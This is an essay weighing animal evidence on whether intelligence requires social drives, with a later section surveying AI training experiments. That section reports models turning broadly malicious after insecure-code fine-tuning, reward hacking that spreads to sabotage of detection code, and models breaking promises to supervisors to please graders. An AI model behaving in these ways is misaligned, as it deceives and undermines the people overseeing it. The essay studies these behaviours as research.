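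Part of the dispute is about which measure of the brain matters. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that sociality usually correlates with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, whereas diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. Dunbar still defends the social brain hypothesis in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), arguing that primates fall into several grades with increasingly demanding social skills, and that treating them as a single group makes real correlations look weaker.

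Grabowski and colleagues found that both camps were partly right. Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not. Brains tended to grow when species moved to more complex mating systems and to shrink when they began eating leaves. Group size had a slight effect, but in the opposite direction to Dunbar's prediction. In their model, doubling group size would make brains 2.7% smaller over 73 million years of primate history.

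The broadest review, *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024), combined 584 results from 103 studies. It found a positive link between sociality and cognition across species, among individuals within a species, and in studies of how animals develop. Most of this work concerns mammals and birds, and even there the measurements are not always reliable. *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses* (Hooper, Brett and Thornton, 2022) examined data on more than 1,000 bird species and found that brain size estimates for the same species varied substantially between datasets.

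A modest link between sociality and cognition among mammals and birds therefore seems likely, but sociality here means group size and mating system, which are poor measures of motives. An animal can live in a herd because it is safer from predators there, without forming bonds with the others. And even if Humphrey was right that our ancestors evolved intelligence because other primates posed hard problems, a neural network gets its hard problems from the people who train it, and those problems need not be social.

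### Self-control and solitary animals

Brain size is only a stand-in for intelligence, so Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested behaviour directly in 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) describes their two tasks. In one, an animal learned to reach into the side of an opaque cylinder for food, then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing straight at the visible food. In the other, the food was always in the same place until the experimenter moved it while the animal watched. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size mattered most. Social group size was not a strong predictor. Species with more varied diets also tended to do better, particularly among primates.

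Later tests on birds suggest that the result about brain size is less general than it seemed. In *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018) gave the cylinder task to great tits, whose brains are about 0.1% the volume of a chimpanzee's. The tits passed 80% of the time, nearly as often as apes and crows. The result about diet also has an exception. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (2025) cites a study in which pheasants that did badly on such tasks had broader diets.

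The cylinder task may also reveal little about intelligence. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes holding back a movement, which is all the cylinder requires, from the more demanding ability to turn down a small reward now for a larger one later. MacLean's study doesn't support the idea that sociable animals are cleverer, but it is at most weak evidence against it.

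Orangutans were among the 36 species, according to PsyPost's *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014). Zador and LeCun cited orangutans, which are mostly solitary, as intelligent without being domineering. Orangutans are a weaker example of intelligence without attachment, because their young stay with their mothers for years and the species may have inherited its large brain from apes that lived in groups.

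The octopus is a better test because its last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. Octopuses navigate, use tools and solve problems, and some play. Most live alone, give their young little or no care, and die after breeding once. Cannibalism is also common among cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish.

Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, read 3,933 papers to collect data on the 79 cephalopod species with brain measurements. They had preregistered their predictions. After adjusting for body size and ancestry, species living on or near the seafloor had nervous systems about 0.58 standard deviations larger than open-water species (95% credible interval 0.08 to 1.07). Gregarious species had nervous systems about 0.26 standard deviations smaller than solitary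 ones, but the interval (−0.60 to 0.17) includes zero. The result was almost the same for squid and cuttlefish alone.

Basava and colleagues propose that shallow seafloors offer plenty of food to an animal that can work out how to get it, and that this food supplies the energy a large brain needs. Their data are correlations and don't establish this. Sorting species into "solitary" and "gregarious" is also crude, since a shoal of squid is very different from a troop of baboons. But the octopus's abilities are well established, and they show that an animal can use tools and solve problems without the social life of a mammal. Basava and colleagues also cite African mole-rats and reptiles, in which solitary species tend to have larger brains.

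No octopus has language or mathematics, so social drives could still be necessary at a higher level of intelligence. The octopus is intelligent without being social, but it still has drives to hunt, hide from predators and seek mates, so it is not an example of intelligence without self-preservation.

### Why related species count for less

The more than twenty species of macaque all live in groups and have fairly large brains, probably because their common ancestor did. If so, a researcher who treats each species as separate evidence that sociality and large brains go together is counting a single past event more than twenty times.

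A standard formula shows how much information can disappear. If every pair among n observations has a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations for estimating an average. Twenty species with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 20 / 18.1, or about 1.1.

An early analysis of carnivores found that species with large brains for their size were more often social. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* describes how Finarelli and Flynn removed the dog family from the data in 2009, and the trend disappeared. The dog family alone had produced it. Bears and the weasel family are largely solitary but still have relatively large brains. Some link remained, since social species had a larger cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, relative to their size. *Why big brains?* (2021) found that ecology predicted brain size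 in carnivores, whereas both ecology and sociality predicted it in primates.

Biologists correct for ancestry by building the family tree into their statistics. The usual method assumes that two species resemble each other in proportion to the history they share. Grabowski and colleagues object that it also assumes that brains adapt instantly to a new way of life, which can't be right if species stay similar to their ancestors for a long time. They instead estimated how fast brains adapt, and for primates as a whole the rate was so low that many species are probably still far from the brain size their present way of life favours. The correction therefore depends on a theory of how brains evolve, so different theories can give different results for the same animals.

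### What the pattern in animals can support

If every animal as intelligent as an ape, an elephant, a dolphin or a crow has social drives, how strongly does that suggest that intelligence requires them?

Say that the person starts by giving the requirement a probability of 20%. If it is real, the pattern was certain to appear. If it is not real, the pattern could still have appeared through some accident of evolution, such as a shared ancestor that already cared for its young. Let q be the probability of that. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the requirement once the person has seen the pattern is

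0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q)

If q is 90%, the answer is 0.2 / 0.92, or about 22%. The person has learned almost nothing, because the pattern was likely either way. If q is 30%, the answer is 0.2 / 0.44, or about 45%. So the number of clever, sociable animals matters less than how likely that pattern would have been without any requirement.

There are good reasons to think q is high. Nearly all mammals and birds depend on parental care when young, so their ancestors had at least one strong social bond before any of them became highly intelligent. Humphrey's hypothesis raises q further. If the demands of social life made intelligence a net advantage, intelligent animals would evolve mostly in sociable species, even if an intelligent mind had no need of company. The better the social brain hypothesis explains animals, the less we can infer from their sociability about minds that became intelligent for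 some other reason. If diet was the main cause, intelligent solitary animals should be more common, which lowers q, but then the octopus looks like one of them.

Independent cases would provide stronger evidence. If three separate lineages had each become intelligent, and each had a 90% chance of being sociable by accident, q would be 0.9³, or 73%, and the probability that intelligence requires sociability would rise to 26%. If each lineage had a 30% chance instead, the probability would rise to 90%. Mistaking relatives for independent cases can therefore greatly inflate this probability. Someone who counted twenty closely related species as twenty lineages, each with a 90% chance, would put q at 12% and the probability of the requirement at 67%, when the evidence supports little more than 22%.

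For self-preservation, q is close to 100%. Worms and flies avoid danger too, because animals that fail to avoid it leave few descendants, whatever their intelligence. The fact that every intelligent animal protects itself is therefore almost no evidence that intelligence requires a survival instinct. Reasons to expect a machine to protect itself have to come from other arguments, such as Russell's point that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

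The calculation assumes that intelligence strictly requires social drives. The pattern is weaker evidence for the claim that social drives only make intelligence easier to acquire, because that claim predicts the pattern less strongly.

### Guppies bred for large brains

Unlike researchers who study the evolutionary record, breeders can select for one trait and see which others change in animals with the same ancestors, tanks and food.

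Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, defend an experiment that bred guppies for larger and smaller brains. The experiment, detailed in *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, began with three separate populations of 75 pairs each. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair breed at least twice before killing the parents and weighing their brains. In each population, they bred one line from the offspring of parents with the largest brains for their body length and another from the offspring of parents with the smallest. Repeating the selection in three populations reduces the risk of mistaking chance differences for effects of selection.

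Brain size responded quickly. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the lines differed by 9% after two generations. In the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish also had 11.9% more neurons.

The effects on intelligence were real but uneven. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning task. Healy and Rowe disputed that this showed better learning, and the 2013 paper is a reply to them. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males were quicker to learn the way through a maze to a female. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a test of 96 seventh-generation females in which the rewarded choice kept switching. Brain size made no difference to how they went about learning it.

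Other traits changed along with the brain. Males from the large-brained lines had more developed sexual traits. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, found that larger brains went with a more "proactive" personality, meaning a tendency to be bold and quick to explore. The breeder's equation predicts such correlated responses whenever the same genes affect two traits.

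Bold guppies are not necessarily sociable, so researchers would have to measure sociability separately, by testing whether fish from larger-brained lines have a stronger preference for swimming with others. Even a clear result would apply to the genes of one fish species, not to the parameters of a neural network. The method does carry over, because AI developers can train a network for one ability and measure what else changes, with far better records than any breeder has.

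### Butterfly eyespots

Experiments on guppies show that selecting for one trait can change another, but not whether a breeder could have changed one without the other. Butterfly experiments give clearer evidence on this, and the result differs between two traits on the same wing.

*Bicyclus* butterflies have a row of eyespots along the edge of each wing, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring. When breeders select for a larger or more golden spot in one position, the other spots change in the same way. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen and colleagues, 2008) reports that size and colour are both strongly correlated from spot to spot. From those correlations alone, one would expect the two traits to be about equally hard to change in one spot without changing the others.

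Patrícia Beldade and colleagues (2002) selected butterflies for a large spot at the front of the wing and a small one behind it, and in other lines for the reverse. Both combinations evolved readily. Allen and colleagues later tried the same with colour, selecting for more gold in one spot and more black in the other. The two spots could become more golden together or blacker together, but they did not evolve in opposite directions.

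The difference comes from how the spots develop. Cells at the centre of each spot release a chemical signal, and its strength largely determines the spot's size. Because each spot has its own source, selection can enlarge one spot while shrinking another. Colour depends on how the surrounding wing tissue responds to the signal. If the tissue responds in much the same way all over the wing, a genetic change to that response changes the colour of every spot.

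A correlation between two traits therefore doesn't show whether they can be separated, so neither side of the argument about minds can rely on correlation alone. Even a perfect correlation between intelligence and sociability in animals might be like the one in eyespot size, which a few generations of the right selection undid, or like the one in colour, which selection did not undo. To find out, we would need to know how brains produce the two traits and whether a shared mechanism is involved. The butterfly experiments don't show whether a neural network would use such a mechanism.

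### The Russian foxes

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness towards people. This reverses the guppy design, because the breeders selected for a social trait and looked for changes in everything else. *The domestication of the larynx* (2024) gives the usual account, in which the breeders chose foxes only by how tame they were when young, and within six generations the foxes were wagging their tails and some had white spots, floppy ears and curly tails. Dogs have many of these features too. On this account, a single change in temperament brings with it a set of other traits, which biologists call the domestication syndrome.

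Lord and colleagues (2019) objected that the foxes were not wild to begin with. Their ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada. *Fear and Foxes* notes that genetic evidence supports this history and that farmers on Prince Edward Island had favoured foxes that had beautiful fur and would breed in captivity. According to *Being a Dog*, the Canadian population had been selected for docility for more than 50 generations. If some of the traits were already present in the farm foxes, Belyaev's selection for tameness didn't create them, and a few unusual founders could have made them common.

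A study of skulls supports the objection. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021) compared wild foxes, farm foxes that nobody had selected for tameness, and foxes from Belyaev's tame line. The skulls of the two farmed groups resembled each other more than either resembled the wild skulls. Much of the change therefore probably happened before selection for tameness began in 1959. The researchers call the result preliminary because their samples were small.

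Supporters of the domestication syndrome can cite research that bred wild-caught rats, selecting only for tameness, and still found other changes in their behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry. But biologists disagree about which traits belong to the syndrome and what causes it. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) attributes the shared changes to the way domestication disrupts animals' reproduction.

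None of this casts doubt on the tameness itself. Breeders greatly changed how foxes respond to people in a few dozen generations, without selecting for or against intelligence. That suggests that, at least in foxes, social motives can be adjusted while the rest of the mind works much as before. It does not show that such motives can be removed, since a tame fox has, if anything, more social interest than a wild one.

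Lord's objection also applies to some experiments on AI. If a researcher trains an existing language model for one trait and several others change, the new training may have linked the traits, or they may already have been linked in the model, just as the farm foxes may have had white spots before the experiment began. A network trained from random parameters is the closest equivalent to a wild-caught rat, because it has no earlier training that could have linked the traits.

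### Evolving cooperation on a computer

Simulations avoid the problem of ancestry because researchers can start with minds that have no evolutionary history. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) tested whether social life could make the benefits of intelligence outweigh its drawbacks by evolving small neural networks that played games with each other.

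In the first game, the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 6 points each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. A player therefore scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does, but a pair that keeps cooperating scores much more than a pair that keeps defecting. The second game, snowdrift, uses different scores, so that a player facing a defector does better by cooperating, just as a stranded driver would rather clear the road alone than stay stuck with another driver who won't help.

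Each network received the two players' scores from the last round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. The researchers measured intelligence by the number of nodes between input and output, from none to 20. Some of these nodes did calculations and others stored a memory of earlier rounds. A network with no such nodes always did the same thing. Each extra node reduced fitness slightly, to represent the energy that brain tissue uses. In each generation, 50 networks all played each other, and those with higher scores left more offspring, with random mutations to their connections and number of nodes. The researchers ran ten simulations of each game, each lasting 50,000 generations.

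Some networks evolved to copy what the other player had done, often forgiving one defection before they retaliated. Others evolved to cooperate at first and then exploit the other player. Selection for intelligence was strongest when cooperation was beginning to spread, because a network then gained most from telling cooperators and defectors apart. In the snowdrift game, the more common these responsive strategies became, the more a network benefited from having enough nodes to outwit them. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only once cooperation was already common.

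This result supports Humphrey's mechanism, since dealing with others was enough to make larger networks evolve. It can't show that social problems drove the evolution of intelligence in primates, because the simulated world contained no other problems that could have favored intelligence.

In the prisoner's dilemma, more intelligent populations, meaning those with larger networks, cooperated less on average, with a correlation of −0.23. In the snowdrift game the correlation was 0.009, which is too small to matter. The range of cooperation increased with intelligence in both games. Intelligent populations reached higher levels of cooperation than simple ones could, then lost them when defectors moved in and exploited the cooperators.

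These networks resemble AI more than guppies do, but unlike networks in ordinary training, they reproduced and competed. They were also extremely small and had no companions to become attached to, only a pair of scores, so the result concerns cooperative behaviour rather than a wish for company. Within those limits, it is evidence against the hope that intelligence brings goodwill, even among minds that evolve entirely through dealing with each other.

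In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that infers what other agents believe and want from how they behave, and cooperates with those it infers are like itself. Cooperation emerged in evolutionary simulations with these agents. But the researchers had designed the agent to be willing to cooperate with its own kind, and it used its theory of mind to identify which agents those were.

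A model by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, which Basava and colleagues used for their predictions about cephalopods, includes problems that an animal can solve alone. Simulated animals with larger brains need more food but can store more useful knowledge, which they acquire by trial and error or by learning from others. Under most of the conditions the researchers tried, the animals came to rely mainly on their own trial and error. They learned mostly from each other in only a small range of conditions, and an even narrower range led to the runaway growth of culture seen in humans. Larger brains could also evolve among the solitary learners, as long as knowledge brought in enough food to sustain those brains.

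In this model, heavy reliance on others requires knowledge to pass accurately between individuals, and extreme reliance requires access to many individuals who know different things. An animal has to live among others to get that access, whereas a language model gets it from its training text.

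## Training experiments on couplings between traits in AI models

The networks in McNally's simulations had at most 20 nodes, but researchers can also experiment on the language models people use. They train a model for one trait, as breeders selected guppies for large brains, and measure what else changes. They can also repeat the training from the same starting point with one detail changed. Since 2025, several groups have found traits that increase together in these models, though nobody intended the combination.

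The experiments use two kinds of training. In fine-tuning, engineers train an existing model further on a smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be another model or an ordinary program, such as a set of tests for computer code.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

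Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which later appeared in Nature. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains an undisclosed security hole. Then they asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Emergent misalignment is now the general name for broad bad behaviour that a model develops after training on a narrow bad behaviour.

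As a control, the researchers kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that users wanted the code for a legitimate purpose such as a computer security class. A model trained on these examples hardly ever gave misaligned answers, so the code alone didn't cause the effect. The effect probably depended on what the examples implied about whoever was answering, since a person who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is likely to be malicious, but giving the same flaw to a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

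None of the 6,000 coding exercises describes enslaving humans, so GPT-4o must have associated the two kinds of behaviour before fine-tuning.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the association inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which have a recognisable meaning, and compared these features before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. One feature that became more active had previously responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, this is evidence that it is a cause of misaligned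 answers and not only correlated with them.

A persona feature is fairly similar to a gene that affects several traits, because gradient descent can raise or lower many behaviours at once by changing how active the feature is. But the model presumably learned its characters from human text, and a network trained on something else might have no such feature. The link between behaviours was also easy to undo, since fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

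### Cheating in reinforcement learning

Emergent misalignment can also arise when nobody supplies bad examples. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task, for example by making a testing program stop early and report success. To study the effects of reward hacking, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing such cheats, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025).

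As the model learned to cheat, other kinds of misbehaviour increased too. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent, so the coupling between cheating and other misbehaviour had broken in only one of the two settings.

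In the most informative treatment, the researchers changed only the framing, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. As in the experiment with insecure code, training on the same act led to much less misbehaviour elsewhere when the context allowed the act than when the context made it a betrayal.

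Cheating and sabotage seem to share an internal cause in language models, as the colours of a butterfly's eyespots do. Engineers can separate cheating from sabotage by changing what cheating means in its context, but butterfly breeders have no equivalent method.

### How a reward raises traits it does not mention

Couplings can come from reinforcement learning as well as from shared causes inside a network. Reinforcement learning can amplify a trait just because it is more common in answers that earn high rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this effect "trait hitchhiking" and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology.

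Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as 1 if the answer agrees with the user's suggestion and 0 if it does not. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The trait's average level is E[s] before the step and E[ωs] after it, where E means the average over the answers the model gave before the step. Because probabilities always add up to 1, the average of ω is 1, and the change in the trait is therefore

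ΔT = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

A trait rises if answers that show it tend to gain probability, even if the trait did nothing to earn the reward. (A second term appears if the amount of the trait in a given answer can itself change, as it can for a feature of the network's internal activity.)

Take a model answering arithmetic questions that come with a suggested answer. Suppose it follows the suggestion 20% of the time and works out its own answer otherwise. Suggestions are right 75% of the time and the model's own answers 40% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 47%. The grader rewards only correctness. Let one training step multiply the probability of each correct answer by 1.106 and each wrong answer by 0.906, which leaves the total at 1. Following suggestions then rises to

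0.2 × (0.75 × 1.106 + 0.25 × 0.906) = 21.12%

If suggestions were right only 25% of the time, a step of the same strength would lower it to 19.52%. Repeating the first kind of step many times could produce a model that nearly always agrees with the user, even though no reward was based directly on agreement.

Soubki and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and rewarded it only for correct answers. In different training runs, the questions came with suggested answers that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then tested each trained model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether its answer changed when the suggestion changed. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Those trained with less reliable suggestions, or none, ignored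 them.

They also tracked 15 internal features of a slightly larger model while it learned to solve word problems. Features associated with high reward at the start generally became more active, and those associated with low reward became less active. Most of this change happened within three to five training steps, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

The researchers compare hitchhiking to the spotted coats and floppy ears of Belyaev's foxes. The comparison is loose, even setting aside the doubts about where those traits came from. In the arithmetic experiment, the correlation came from the questions, and the researchers could remove it by making the suggestions less reliable. If the foxes' traits did come with tameness, the link was in their biology, and the breeders could not simply change it.

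The Price equation accounts for past changes but does not forecast a whole training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecasting rule taken from population genetics. For each batch of training, the rule multiplies how common a behaviour is by its average advantage under the reward and by a constant for the training method. Using measurements from before reinforcement learning began and a constant fitted to a single run, the rule predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions.

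This is very similar to natural selection, but the mathematics differs for rare behaviours. In biology, the replicator equation describes how the shares of competing types change. If one of two types has share w and an advantage of a, its share grows at the rate w(1 − w)a. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent on a model's mixture of strategies closely resembles this equation, but with two strategies the growth rate is 2w²(1 − w)²a. A strategy that the model uses half the time therefore spreads about 25 times as fast as one with the same advantage that it uses 1% of the time under the replicator equation, but about 640 times as fast under gradient ascent. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar effect, in which whatever is already common becomes more common.

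In this simplified case, reinforcement learning depends even more on its starting point than natural selection does. Whether it would amplify a drive such as attachment depends on whether the starting model ever acts on that drive and whether the answers that show it receive more reward.

### Siding with the grader

A disposition to find out what the grader rewards and do it could help a model earn rewards on almost any task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, since a model can cheat out of habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

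Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader and another authority prefer. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and the other authority prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned the second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Putting the information in a prompt would have been less reliable, because the model might disbelieve it or suspect a test.

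The swap is essential because a model that learned only that graders like a certain coding style might adopt it after inferring that users like it too. When the documents describe graders and users as having conflicting preferences, adopting the graders' style can't be a way to please users.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning for capabilities, with no safety training. They first tested conflicts over matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little, so reinforcement learning had not just made the model more obedient to everyone.

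In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which then turned out to be necessary to finish its task. When the documents claimed that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time. When they claimed the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

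The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the large gap came mainly from the model becoming more honest when it thought honesty would score well. This is worrying for anyone who has to rely on its honesty when no grader is present.

The shorter account in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. It also describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. On a question of coding style unrelated to cheating, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one model. It rose far less in the other, which had also learned to cheat less thoroughly.

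It is uncertain how general the trend is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. It doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently.

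Reward-seeking resembles the way a social animal seeks the approval of a dominant one, but we can infer little from this resemblance about why the model seeks reward. An animal may innately want approval because approval helped its ancestors survive. The model might care about the grader's approval for its own sake or only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and the measurements of Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between these possibilities. If the model seeks approval only as a means, its final goal could be almost anything.

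### Why varied training favours general strategies

A model can learn a separate trick for each training task or a single strategy that works on all of them. As the number of different tasks grows, the model gets less practice with each trick, but every task gives it practice with the general strategy.

Suppose a model can learn either a separate trick for each kind of task or one general strategy for all of them, and makes 1,000 practice attempts with each approach. After n attempts on one kind of task, the trick for that task succeeds n / (n + 50) of the time. The general strategy is harder to learn, succeeding n / (n + 200) of the time, but practice on any task counts. With a single kind of task, the trick succeeds 95% of the time and the general strategy 83%. If the 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over four kinds of task, each trick gets only 250 attempts, and both approaches succeed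 83% of the time. With 100 kinds of task, each trick gets 10 attempts and succeeds 17% of the time, while the general strategy still succeeds 83% of the time.

This can happen even if practice transfers imperfectly. With 100 kinds of task and 10 attempts at each, if a fraction c of the practice on one task helps with another, the general strategy gets the equivalent of 10 + 990c attempts at each task. It beats the tricks when c is above about 3%.

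*Physics of RL* describes a richer toy model, in which an AI gets more practice at an approach as it uses it more. The general strategy, reward-seeking, competes with local tricks. On a single task, reward-seeking can win because it starts with a higher success rate than the local trick or because the AI gets better at it faster. Adding similar tasks has the same effect as speeding up learning, and the size of the effect depends on how well each approach transfers. If reward-seeking has an initial advantage and transfers at least as well as the tricks, it can win with enough task variety even if it is very rare at the start. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking wins and where it loses is almost a straight line, so each tenfold drop in reward-seeking's starting probability requires multiplying the variety of tasks by roughly the same factor.

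The post acknowledges that its model makes some unrealistic assumptions. The model treats every attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at the task one way never helps the AI do it the other way. A commenter also pointed out that arithmetic generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Training on varied tasks favours anything useful on many of them, including careful planning, checking one's work and perhaps a sincere effort to do what the user asked. To predict that reward-seeking will prevail, one has to show that it earns more reward than those do.

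Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) goes beyond toy models. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

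This has a rough parallel in evolution. An animal in a stable environment can rely on fixed responses, but one that faces many different problems may do better with general learning. The parallel applies to ways of solving problems, though, and variety alone doesn't favor a desire for company or rank. Such desires would spread in training only if they helped a model earn rewards across many tasks.

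### Predicting motives from what training rewards

The behavioural selection model uses this reasoning to predict an AI's motives. In its simplest version, according to *Physics of RL*, patterns of thought that correlate with high reward become more common during reinforcement learning. To apply the model, one takes a possible motive, works out what an AI with that motive would do in training, and asks whether those actions would increase the motive's influence on the AI's later behaviour.

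Suppose a coding agent earns reward for passing tests, some of which contain mistakes. An agent that wants to write correct code does well but loses points whenever a test is wrong. An agent with one of three other kinds of motive could in principle earn the maximum. It might want reward or something closely tied to it. It might want some distant outcome, and seek high scores because they help it keep its influence until it can pursue that outcome. Or it might have narrow habits, each suited to some of the tasks, which together produce answers that pass the tests.

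All three kinds of AI would behave alike in training, so reward alone can't determine which one develops. The prediction also depends on what the model was like at the start, which motives are simplest to represent, and how much thinking each motive requires before the AI can act. Motives that earn less than the maximum reward can also survive, because training rarely continues until behaviour is perfect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a larger family of motives that do well in training, with no special advantage over the others, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

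The second kind of motive fits the orthogonality thesis well. If an AI that wanted to count the sand on Boracay understood how training worked, it would have the same reason to score highly as one that wanted to make paperclips. Training would favour both for their behaviour and would not determine their final goals. The model therefore gives some support to instrumental convergence but none to the idea that training forces capable systems towards a few final goals.

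### Changing the data or the framing

Developers have broken several of these couplings, usually without losing the ability they were training for. For example, the control in the insecure code experiment kept the same code and changed only the request. Inoculation prompting left a more serious problem because the model still learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues call the method a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

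Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer shows an unwanted trait. They did not test this method, which requires a reliable way to recognise the trait. It could also fail with a reward-seeking model, which might learn where graders penalise the behaviour and continue it elsewhere.

Removing the training examples that show a trait often fails to remove the trait. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini models pick up when engineers fine-tune them on answers written by another model, the "teacher". These traits included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of questions, dropping the questions from training did not remove either trait, but having a different teacher answer them did. The researchers still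 don't know which properties of the answers carry the traits.

So engineers can often break a coupling once they know what causes it, but finding the cause may be difficult.

### Dispositions, intelligence and goals

Almost all of these experiments link one disposition to another. Models that wrote insecure code also showed malice, models that cheated also engaged in sabotage, and training a model to cheat made it more attentive to its grader. None of them shows that a model acquires a drive by becoming more intelligent, which is the coupling that would count against the orthogonality thesis.

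Some training experiments suggest that a model's goals can vary independently of its ability. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned twice, separately, on the same insecure code, the result was mostly harmless or frequently malicious depending on how the user requests in the training data were phrased. To check their measurements, Højmark and colleagues also trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had been trained to please. A modest amount of training can therefore change whose wishes a model follows at a given level of ability. This is some evidence for the orthogonality thesis, though only across a few dispositions that all occur in human writing.

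To find out whether intelligence itself brings a drive with it, researchers would need to vary capability while keeping the rest of the training as similar as possible. Comparing early and late versions of o3 comes close, since the later ones were presumably more capable. But the later versions had also been graded for longer, and that alone may explain why they cared more about the grader. Training models of several sizes on the same tasks would help separate the two explanations. Højmark and colleagues expect capability to matter, because a model that understands its own situation can discover reward-seeking more easily with the same amount of training.

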